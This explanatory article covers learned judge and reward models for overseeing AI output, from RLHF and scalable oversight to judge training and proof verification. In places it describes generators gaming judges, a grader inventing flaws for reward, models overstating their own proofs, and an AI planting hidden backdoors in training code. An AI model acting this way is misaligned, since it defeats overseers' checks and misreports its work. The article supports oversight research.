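# Learned judge models for human oversight of AI outputs too numerous to check

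## What is a learned judge, and why would people need one?

A learned judge is an AI model that scores, ranks, or accepts and rejects another AI model's outputs in place of a person. Developers make one by training a model on a limited number of human judgments, or by giving a general-purpose model written grading instructions. They use judges to pick which of many answers to show a user, to supply the reward signal when they train other models, and to grade models on benchmarks. People need judges because a language model can write far more answers than anyone can read.

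A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an answer 500 tokens long (most of a page) has 50,000^500 possible forms, or about 10^2,349. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and a trained model gives them almost no probability. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured how far this narrows the choice. Its "branching factor", the exponential of the model's average entropy per token, is effectively the number of plausible next tokens at a typical step. Tuning a model to behave as an assistant can cut the factor from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer, and it usually falls further as the answer goes on. Even with a factor of 1.2 at each of 500 tokens, the model would have about 4 × 10^39 plausible answers, and at 1.05 it would have about 40 billion. Many of these would differ only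 in phrasing, so the count overstates the number of distinct ideas, but there would still be far too many answers for people to read.

An *answer space* is the set of all outputs a model could give to a question. Suppose a company asks a coding model to fix a bug in a large program. The company runs the model until it has a million candidate code changes, but its engineers only have time to read twenty. At ten minutes a change, one engineer would need about 80 working years to read them all.

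*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) described a system for programming contests that wrote a large set of programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the remaining programs and submitted at most ten. It solved 34.2% of the unseen problems in the paper's test set. AlphaCode could filter programs by running them, but most work that people want from AI comes with no such test. A learned judge is an attempt to supply one.

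### Too many, too long, too hard

Human checking runs short for several reasons, and discussions of AI oversight often run them together.

An engineer could judge any one of the million code changes in an hour, but there aren't enough hours to check them all. Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather than Qualitative Problem*, argued that this is the central case and that people neglect it in favour of superhuman outputs nobody could understand. He pointed out that in practice a project has to decide how much human labour to spend on each action, and that this determines how subtle a problem the overseers can catch. He also separated problems of throughput (too few grades for the money) from problems of latency (grades that arrive too late, while an AI agent waits for approval).

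The growing volume of code already seems to be reducing human review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined code review at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the starting rate on changes with traceable AI use and to 46% on the rest. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a cleaner change needs fewer of them, and people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. Even so, Bodkin and colleagues expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm oversight long before its difficulty does.

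A single output, such as a novel or the log of an agent's week of work, can also be too long for a person to check. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A Theoretical Case-Study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, modeled this limit mathematically by letting people give feedback only on outputs below a threshold size. They showed that when people can compare outputs but not score them, feedback on the small pieces is not enough, and the learner also needs feedback on the higher-level choices. This fits ordinary experience, since a novel can be bad even if each chapter is good on its own.

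Other outputs are so hard to understand that a person can read them to the end and still be unable to grade them. *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives as examples machine code, a folded protein, the internal activations of a neural network, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem show up only later. More time helps little. The boundary is blurry, though. If checking one action would cost more than the whole project, as Shlegeris observed, it doesn't matter whether anyone could understand it in principle.

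A judge trained on human grades is better suited to outputs that are too numerous for people to check than to outputs that are too hard for them. In the first case the grades are sound and the judge extends them to more outputs, but in the second some of the grades are wrong and the judge learns those mistakes too. Ye and Benton (2026) drew the same distinction in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, which studies experts who can grade well but can grade only a small number of outputs. Real tasks can have both problems. For example, each of the company's million changes might run to 5,000 lines and touch cryptographic code that only two people on the staff understand.

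### The scheme

In the company's case, using a judge would go like this:

1. People grade a sample. The engineers gather a few thousand past code changes and mark each one good or bad, or say which of two is better.
2. Developers train a judge on the grades, so that it predicts what an engineer would have said.
3. The judge scores all million candidates.
4. People check what comes out. The engineers read the twenty changes with the highest scores and decide whether to use any of them.

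Developers can then feed the verdicts from step 4 back into step 2 and go round again.

The engineers can now choose among a million changes using a few thousand grades and twenty careful readings. But they rely on the judge alone for the other 999,980 changes. Step 4 catches bad changes that the judge liked, but it cannot catch good changes that the judge rejected unless the engineers also spend some of their reading time on the rejects.

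### Where it came from

The scheme took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn reward. They wanted to teach simulated robots behaviours such as backflips, for which it is unclear how to write a reward formula by hand. Having a person reward every action was impractical, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better of the two, taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network learned to predict their picks, and the robot trained with those predictions as its reward. The contractors kept comparing new clips during training, which corrected the predictor as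 the robot's behaviour changed. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as the backflip.

Leike and colleagues turned this into a research programme the following year under the name *reward modelling*. It assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For tasks where people cannot judge the result unaided, they proposed *recursive reward modelling*. Developers first train an agent, A₁, from human feedback alone. A₁ then helps people evaluate the outputs of a second agent, A₂, while they train it. A₂ helps with A₃, and so on.

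Leike and colleagues gave the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Grading it directly would mean reading every novel from start to finish. Instead, assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of those jobs is simpler than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants by ordinary reward modelling. The recursion is meant for outputs that are too long or too hard to check, while the basic scheme handles outputs that are too numerous. The researchers acknowledged that if the assistants leave out some aspect of the novel, the novel-writing agent may do anything with that aspect. They also did not know whether small errors at one level would grow into larger ones at the next.

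Researchers group all this under the term *scalable oversight*, which they usually trace to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, but its meaning has shifted. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines it as supervising models effectively with limited resources and bandwidth, which covers the company's million code changes. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Using one name for these two different problems probably explains some of the confusion between having too many outputs to check and having outputs that are too hard to check.

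### How common judges are now

Judge models are now routine in training and evaluation. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that developers use them to select training data, provide rewards during training, and rank several outputs before a user sees one.

In training, the main alternative to a learned judge is a fixed check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. This works for mathematics and much of programming. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A judge model marks each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into a single reward. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the conventional reward model, which is trained on extensive human annotation and returns only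 a number. Instead, the model being trained also does the grading, reasoning in text against rubrics. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the model, reports that this took only a small, varied set of human annotations. However, when grading, the model may miss the same problems it missed when writing.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed evaluation methods in 3,334 conference papers on open-ended text generation. Judge models appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, so judge models were more common that year. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking the judge against people.

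Researchers sometimes use the same judge for training and evaluation. *MatrixReward* (2026), a paper on training models for open-ended writing, used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to supply the training reward and then to grade the results on four benchmarks. A higher score after such training could reflect better writing or a closer fit to what that judge scores highly, and the benchmark scores alone cannot separate the two.

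Leading laboratories may already have to use models to judge model outputs. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, as saying that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one wrote.

### The working vocabulary

The *judge score* is the judge's output for an answer. *True quality* is how good the answer is by the standard people care about. For a code change, that means repairing the fault without breaking something else or introducing a security vulnerability. A *reward model* is a judge that outputs a single number. The *generator* is the model that writes the answers, and a *critic* is a model that points out specific flaws for a judge or a person to check. Since nobody can observe true quality directly on most tasks, experimenters often use a stronger model or an exact test as a substitute. Papers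 tend to call this substitute "gold", but *reference grader* is a plainer name.

The simplest way to use a judge is *best-of-N*, which means drawing N answers from the generator and keeping the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the generator, so best-of-N can only find answers that the generator already produces occasionally. The generator's *coverage* is how likely it is to produce a good answer at all. If one code change in 100,000 is good, a batch of twenty has a 0.02% chance of containing a good one, while a batch of a million will contain about ten.

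In *reinforcement learning against a judge*, the generator writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more probable. After training, a single answer may be as good as the best of many from the original generator. But thousands of rounds of adjustment have also pushed the generator towards whatever the judge rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake.

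Either method moves the answers away from the generator's original habits, and *KL divergence* measures how far. If p₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, and p(y) its probability after selection or training, then

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / p₀(y) )

with the sum running over all answers. The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. The value is zero if nothing has changed. If the company keeps only the top twenty changes in a million, each kind of answer that survives has become about 50,000 times as probable as before, and the divergence is ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats.

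Optimising harder for the judge's score tends to raise true quality at first, but past some point the score can rise while true quality falls. This is called *overoptimisation*. *Judge exploitation* occurs when an answer scores well because of the judge's errors rather than because it is good. For example, a broken code change might score well because its comments are confident and tidy. Errors also come from *distribution shift*, a difference between the answers a judge learned from and the ones it now has to score. The company's judge learned from past changes, perhaps mostly written by human programmers, and now has to score a million written by a model.

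A judge that accepts or rejects answers can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance*, which theory papers call a soundness error, passes a bad answer. A *false rejection*, or completeness error, fails a good one. When good answers are rare, a judge with low error rates can still pass more bad answers than good ones. If 1,000 of the million changes are good, a judge that passes 1% of the bad ones and fails 10% of the good ones will pass 9,990 bad changes and 900 good ones. Only about one in twelve of the changes it passes will be good. Exact tests can also pass many bad answers. Li and colleagues found that in earlier collections of programming problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed every test, and so counted as correct, were wrong. Adding tests brought the figure down to 4% in their own collection.

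*Sandwiching* is a way to test oversight while someone can still check the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment with it. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the results at the end. The test requires participants who are less capable than the model, so on each of their two tasks, Bowman and colleagues excluded the results of one participant out of five who had outperformed the model unaided.

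The layers need not be human. Ye and Benton used a strong model as the expert and much weaker models for both the writing and the routine judging. With either humans or models, the method needs a better grader than the overseers being tested. Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, said in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that at some stage there will be no better experts left to hire.

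## Is judging an answer easier than producing one?

For many tasks, judging an answer is easier than producing one. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. But some answers are as hard to judge as they are to produce, and for most open-ended work there are few measurements of whether judging is easier.

The company with a million candidate code changes needs judging to be easier than writing, both for its engineers and for its judge model. Having the engineers grade a few thousand changes is practical only if grading one takes less work than writing one. The judge model is useful only if it can spot faults that the generator failed to avoid.

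### Checking a solution you could not have found

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explained the advantage of judging with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time.

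A standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability. Take this formula, in which a, b and c can each be true or false:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c)

The question is whether any setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. Each bracket is a clause, and every clause needs at least one true term. Suppose someone proposes making a true, b false and c true. The first clause holds because a is true, the second because c is true, and the third because b is false. This setting is a certificate, and checking it took three short steps.

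Three variables have only eight possible settings, so finding a solution is easy too, but 300 variables have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every large formula in polynomial time. Checking a proposed setting is still quick, since a checker would look up at most 3,600 terms for a formula with 1,200 clauses.

Irving and colleagues modelled the human judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time. If H has to answer a question q alone, it can only handle problems in P. If a powerful model proposes an answer x and H only checks it, together they can settle any question of the form

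∃x. H(q, x) = 1

which reads "there is an x that H accepts". These are the problems in NP. So a weak judge can supervise a model that solves problems the judge could never solve alone. (Adding an opponent who attacks the answer extends this, in theory, to a larger class called PSPACE.) Irving and colleagues stress that these are only analogies, and they do not expect practical machine learning to reach such limits.

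The analogy also assumes a perfect checker. A wrong setting always leaves some clause false, so no amount of searching will find one that fools H. A learned judge makes mistakes, and a model that searches through a million answers can find a wrong one that the judge accepts.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

A satisfying setting proves that something exists, but many of the judgments people want are claims about every case. An engineer can prove that a program has a vulnerability by showing one input that breaks it. To prove that the program has no vulnerability, the engineer has to rule out every input, and there may be no short proof. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years.

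The claim that an answer is the best one available has the same problem. Irving and colleagues give the example of someone who asks where to go on holiday and is told "Alaska". Nothing in the answer shows whether somewhere else would be better. They also discuss AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. A novice can count the score at the end of a game, but only a player about as strong as AlphaZero can judge one of its moves, because a move's value depends on all the ways the game could continue.

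Some claims about every case do have a certificate, in the form of a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2, which covers infinitely many cases. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's new model had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof, that is, to rewrite it so that a computer can check every step. Programmers can prove in the same way that code meets a written specification, but the proof does not cover any kind of attack that the specification omits. And by *Rice's theorem*, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

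Checking code is harder still when its author is trying to hide something. Jan Leike, in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gave the example of a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger. An AI that writes training code could plant one in a new model just by controlling the randomness during training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Computational Complexity Theory* that detecting a backdoor before the trigger appears might be impossible. Reviewers may also be afraid to run suspicious code, in which case Leike suggested that rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

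### Computing power or knowledge?

In the NP argument, the model is a far more powerful computer than its judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that an AI's advantage over people more likely comes from facts about the world that it has learned and they have not. They rely on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a theoretical quantum computer could efficiently simulate any computer that can be physically built. Since quantum computers probably cannot solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP efficiently, a superhuman AI probably couldn't either. When an AI does seem to solve such problems, it has probably learned patterns in the cases that occur in nature. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

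If they are right, the NP argument is much weaker for answers that depend on knowledge. Anyone who can read a formula can check a satisfying setting, but a predicted protein shape does not come with evidence that it is correct. Biologists have to measure the protein, or trust the model because it did well on proteins they had already measured. The argument still holds for answers that come with a certificate. Checking a model's setting for the 300 variables takes the same 3,600 lookups however the model found it.

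### Measuring the difference within one model

Theory cannot settle how much easier judging is for a particular model. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worked out a way to measure it. They worked at OpenAI with models in the style of GPT-3, and trained each one to write, judge and criticise answers, so that the judge would know whatever the writer knew. They then compared three abilities:

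- *Generation* (G) is how good the model's own answers are.
- *Discrimination* (D) is how well the model tells flawed answers from sound ones. The researchers asked it whether an answer contained a flaw and computed a score from the probabilities it gave to the two replies: P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).
- *Critique* (C) is how well the model points out a real flaw.

One of their tasks was adding six-digit numbers. A model asked for 505,579 + 900,050 might answer 1,505,629. Discrimination means recognising that this is wrong. A critique has to name a wrong digit and give its correct value. Here, it would say that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. For addition and three other artificial tasks, hand-written programs could mark every answer, verdict and critique. For the main task, summarising one aspect of a text, the researchers relied on human judgments.

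The *generator–discriminator gap* is D minus G. When it is positive, the model can detect flaws in answers it would write itself, so judging is easier for it than producing. The *discriminator–critique gap* is D minus C. When it is positive, the model can detect that some answers are flawed but does not identify the flaws.

The second gap matters because a person can check a specific flaw without checking the whole answer. In the satisfiability task, a critique names a clause that the proposed setting leaves false, so a person can confirm it by reading that clause instead of the whole formula. If a model only reports that an answer is bad, people have nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of critique catching up with discrimination as models grew, and concluded that even large models may detect flaws they do not articulate. Leike, a coauthor, later called the gap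 surprisingly small but was worried that it did not shrink with model size.

These results are weak evidence on whether judging is easier in general. The researchers deliberately picked artificial tasks for which evaluating a critique is easier than evaluating the answer, and models are far stronger now than in 2022.

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are a harder test, because a judge can't tell for certain from a proposal whether the research will work out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. They scored first alone, then again after discussing their disagreements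 in pairs.

Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, the figure was 49% overall, but 68% when the researcher felt strongly confident. The benchmark therefore keeps only the 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with these labels 77% of the time.

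The models did worse than the experts, with accuracies from about 41% to 60%. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so only the best model, Claude Fable 5, beat chance, and it did so narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, small differences between models could be due to chance, but none of the models came close to the experts' accuracy.

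Some of the models' errors came from factors unrelated to the research. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, it got only about four of the other 18 right, whose proposals shared a prompt. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

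The experts' 77% measures how often they agreed with each other on clear cases, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models wrote few tokens and could not search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time. But if the company's engineers agreed on code changes only 53% of the time, a judge trained on their grades would have little to learn from.

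Models do much better at carrying out research than at judging proposals for it. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The best human experts needed 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models and tasks differ from those in *TASTE*, so this doesn't measure the gap directly. One likely reason for the contrast is that a model that runs a bad experiment sees the result and can try something else, but it gets no such feedback when it prefers a bad proposal.

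### Which tasks are easier to check?

Judging is usually easier than producing when people can see the result. Leike's examples include sports, where spectators can tell who is winning even if they could never play at that level, and smartphones, which buyers can compare without being able to build one. He contrasts phones with nutritional supplements, whose contents buyers couldn't check without laboratory equipment. The supplement market is often full of poor products.

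Peer review is a less certain case. Leike cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The committees agreed more often than that, but their agreement does not show that the papers they accepted were right.

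For some tasks, producing an answer is easier than judging one. Leike points out that it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. A computer can also easily encrypt a picture of a dog, but without the key it is very hard to tell whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. It is probably also easier to hide a flaw in a program than to find one.

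For much professional work, no one seems to have measured whether judging an answer is easier than producing one. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test called SoundnessBench from 1,099 real research proposals. They note that benchmarks rarely check whether a model can recognise a flawed method before anyone spends time and computing power on it. Business strategies and policy advice are even harder to study, because the results may take years to arrive and depend on much else besides the advice.

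One task can also call for both easy and hard judgments. An engineer can check that a code change stops a crash by running the program, but working out whether the same change opens a security hole may take longer than writing the change did.

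## How is a judge trained from a limited number of human judgments?

Developers train a judge by adjusting an existing language model until its verdicts match a set of human judgments. The model can already handle a good deal of English, mathematics and programming, so developers need the judgments mainly to teach it which answers to prefer. They can also get more use out of the same judgments by generating extra labels automatically, or by having one model check another.

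The main kinds of judge differ in what they read, what they produce and what training corrects:

| Kind of judge | Input | Output | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A question and one answer | One number | Which of two answers a person preferred |
| Reasoning judge | A question and one or more answers | Written reasoning, then a score or a choice | Whether the final verdict matches a label |
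| Step-level judge | A question and a solution split into steps | A score for each step | A label for each step |
| Rubric judge | A question, an answer and written criteria | A verdict on each criterion or on the whole list | Experts' marks under the same criteria, or none if developers only prompt a general-purpose model |

These kinds overlap. For example, a judge can reason in writing about each item in a rubric.

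### Learning from comparisons

Suppose two of the company's candidate code changes fix the same bug, and an engineer picks the better one. Such choices are easier to collect than marks out of ten, because the engineers don't have to agree on what a seven means. To train a judge on these choices, developers add a small layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal representation of a question and answer into a single number, the score r.

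The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, connects these scores to people's choices. As Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it assumes that each item has a hidden strength. The chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Reward models write the strength as e^r, which lets r be any number, positive or negative:

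P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the person's choice:

loss = ln(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Suppose the reward model scores change A at 1.2 and change B at 0.5. The difference is 0.7, so the model gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.7), or about 0.67, of being the engineer's choice. If the engineer chooses A, the loss is 0.40. If the engineer chooses B, the loss is 1.10, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. If the scores moved to 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, the loss would fall to 0.74. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the change the engineer rejected, so it is twice as large when the engineer chooses B (0.67) as when the engineer chooses A (0.33). Training repeats this over thousands of pairs.

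The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every change for one bug would leave the loss the same, so a score of 3 on one bug may not mean the same as a 3 on another. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, addressed this by penalizing scores far from zero. In one mathematics test, the penalty roughly doubled how much their reward model improved best-of-N selection.

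Fan and colleagues also tested how much a reward model can learn without human judgments. They cut passages of mathematical web text in two and treated each passage's real second half as the chosen answer and second halves from other passages as rejected answers. Training on 11 million tokens of this text raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 7.7 percentage points, and by up to 16.1 points on its mathematics questions. So a judge can learn some of what it needs from ordinary text, although that text only shows what people wrote, which is not always what they would approve of.

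Bradley–Terry also assigns each answer a single strength, so it can't represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose models produce such cycles when they compare answers in pairs. The models also sometimes gave one answer a lower score than another but preferred it in a direct comparison.

### Reasoning before the verdict

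A reward model gives a score without reasons. A reasoning judge writes an assessment that ends in a verdict, either a score or a choice, which a program then reads from the text. Few datasets include example assessments for the judge to copy, so developers usually train it on whether its verdict was right.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained such a judge at DeepSeek for general questions. Given a question and some answers, it writes a set of principles for judging them, criticises each answer by those principles, and scores each from 1 to 10. Training had two stages:

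1. The researchers sampled many assessments from a model. They threw out those with the wrong verdict, as well as questions that the model got right every time, and trained on the rest. On some attempts they told the model which answer was best. This produced more correct verdicts, but the model sometimes skipped the criticism and went straight to the answer it had been given.
2. They used reinforcement learning. For a question with several answers, the judge earned +1 if it gave the best answer the highest score, and −1 otherwise. Nothing in this reward checked the principles or the criticisms themselves.

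Unlike an ordinary reward model, which returns the same score every time, a reasoning judge can write a different assessment on each run, so developers can run it repeatedly and add up the scores. Liu and colleagues ran theirs 32 times per question. They also trained a separate reward model to predict which assessments were correct, and discarded the half it rated lower.

Over four sets of tests, the judge averaged 69.9% with a single assessment, 71.0% with 32 assessments, and 72.8% with 32 assessments and the filter. A Bradley–Terry model trained from the same base model averaged 68.6%, but it did better on questions with checkable answers, scoring 66.7% against 63.2% for the full system. Reasoning also takes a lot of computation. Judging each of the company's million code changes 32 times would require 32 million written assessments.

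### Grading each step

A solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a long solution can fail because of one mistake. An *outcome* judge gives the whole solution one score, while a step-level judge, or *process reward model*, scores each step and adds the scores to get the total reward. If step 5 of an eight-step solution is wrong, a good step-level judge identifies that step.

Step labels cost more than labels for final results, since people have to check every step. Early work relied on people for these labels, and *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues, released a public set called PRM800K. More recent work, according to *GenSelect* (2025), produces step labels automatically by having a model finish the solution many times from different points. For example, if 14 of 20 attempts succeed when they start after step 4, but only one of 20 succeeds after step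 5, then step 5 is probably wrong. The method needs a known final answer, and it can miss an error if the model recovers from it.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) found that step-level scores were noisier than outcome scores, and that outcome judges generalized better to other kinds of task. A generator can also gain reward by adding wordy steps that contribute nothing.

### One judge for many jobs

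Developers often want a single judge that can compare answers, check steps and give ratings. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce trained a family of judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples. The examples cover five tasks: choosing between two answers, finding errors in steps, checking an answer against a reference answer, checking an answer without one, and rating a single answer.

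About 1.4 million training examples came from existing datasets, with labels from people and strong models. Xu and colleagues generated the rest. For some, they started with correct instructions for software tools and had a program insert mistakes, such as an extra argument. For others, they collected up to 20 answers to a question from 12 different models and graded them against a known solution. These methods don't require a person to judge each answer, but they only work for tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

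The judge assessed each example four times and was then trained to write more like one of the assessments that reached a correct verdict. If all four were wrong, the example was dropped. The process was then repeated on a new batch with the updated judge. The risk is that some of the kept assessments reached the right verdict for bad reasons.

Training made the larger judge, FARE-20B, much better at finding errors in steps. Its score on a test of this skill rose from 73.9 to 84.4, close to the 84.6 scored by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5. On JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a hard question, its score rose only from 59.4% to 64.3%, while GPT-5 scored 84.9%. Random guessing scores 25% on JudgeBench because a judge sees each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and must pick the right answer both times.

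FARE-20B was also nearly as good as a perfect judge at choosing among a small model's ten answers to each problem in a mathematics test. Taking a majority vote over 32 of its assessments raised its accuracy by 3.3 points on general knowledge but lowered it by 2 points on one set of programming problems. Voting removes random errors, but if a judge is wrong about a question most of the time, voting makes the mistake more likely.

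### Checking the checker

Proofs are hard for judges to grade because they usually have no final number to compare with a known answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to grade proofs, a second model to check the judge's objections, and a generator to write proofs that satisfy both.

DeepSeekMath-V2 used 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. A model wrote solutions, and mathematicians marked a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a grader to list the flaws in a proof and give it a mark. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the grader's mark and s is the mathematician's. If the mathematician gave 0.5 and the grader gave 0, it earned 0.5.

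With this reward, a grader given a bad proof could get full reward by giving it a mark of 0 and inventing a flaw. So the mathematicians also scored some of the grader's written assessments, and the researchers used those scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the flaws described in an assessment exist and justify the mark. The researchers multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so inventing a flaw now lowered the grader's reward even if the mark was right. The meta-verifier's average score for the assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks were as accurate as before. But the grader had been trained to raise this score, so the true improvement in quality may be smaller.

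Next, they trained the generator. It writes a proof and then an assessment of its own proof, in the same format as the grader's. Its reward is

R = 0.76 × (grader's mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own mark) × (meta-verifier's score for its assessment)

as long as the format is right. A generator that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns nothing. If it admits that the proof is worthless and explains why, it can earn 0.24. A proof with minor errors earns up to 0.62 if the generator gives itself 0.5, but at most 0.50 if it claims full marks. A complete proof that it correctly calls complete can earn 1. The generator therefore does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws.

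As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot and the mathematicians' marking took longer. The researchers automated the marking in stages. The grader assessed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every assessment that reported a flaw. If enough assessments with the lowest mark survived the check, the proof received that mark. If no reported flaw survived, it received 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to the mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking completely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure. (Whether retraining keeps a judge accurate is the subject of a later section.)

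For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, or 4,096 assessments, then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the final proofs:

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved (83.3% of the points) |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, and part of another (73.8%) |
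| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 solved, and the last with minor errors (118 of 120 points) |

The first two results reached gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. These scores are stronger evidence than the paper's comparison with other companies' models on easier problems, because the system's own grader marked that comparison. The proofs of the solved problems passed all 64 assessments, and for the other problems the generator could usually identify the real flaws in its proofs.

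### How developers test a judge

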